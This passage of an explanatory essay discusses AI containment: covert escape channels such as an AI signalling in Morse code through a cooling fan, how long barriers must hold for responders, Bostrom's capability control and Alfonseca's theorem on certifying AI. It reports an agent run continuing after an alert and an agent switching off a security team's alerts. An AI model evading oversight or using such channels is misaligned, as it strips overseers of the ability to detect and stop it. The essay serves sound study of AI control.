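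Another view is that a barrier only has to hold until somebody notices the attack. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely, partly because designers can't anticipate every channel an AI could use to communicate. His example is an AI that signals in Morse code using a cooling fan it controls. He still hopes confinement would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

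Researchers may need years to solve alignment, but responders may need only minutes to stop an attack. An operator can state exactly how long the remaining barriers have to hold for responders to succeed, which is longer than it takes to detect the attack, decide what to do and stop the agent. In OpenAI's September failure, the run continued for more than two hours after the alert, so another layer that held for one hour would have been enough only if staff had acted promptly. A company may therefore gain more from a reliable automatic stop than from another sandbox. This assumes that the alert still works, but an agent can disable it, as happened when one switched off the security team's alerts.

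Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, recommends methods like isolation only as a supplement to alignment. He separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which tries to give it acceptable goals. Capability control includes isolation (or "boxing"), tripwires, incentives, and giving the AI poor hardware or data. The argument for treating these methods as supplements is that people get value from an AI by using its output or letting it act, and its goals matter more with each permission they grant. A model with good goals would also be less likely to look for flaws in its sandbox.

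Before relaxing the isolation, operators would need to know that a model's goals are good enough. Alfonseca and colleagues begin their argument by imagining a perfect box in which experts test a superintelligence before deciding whether to release it, and asking whether the experts could be sure of the result. Their theorem is therefore a more direct objection to certifying an AI as harmless than to keeping it in a box. CSER's reply also applies here, because developers might be able to establish something about one model that they couldn't establish about every possible program. They would still have to run their tests in an environment the model can't tamper with, so even a company that expects to rely mainly on alignment needs isolation good enough to make those tests trustworthy.
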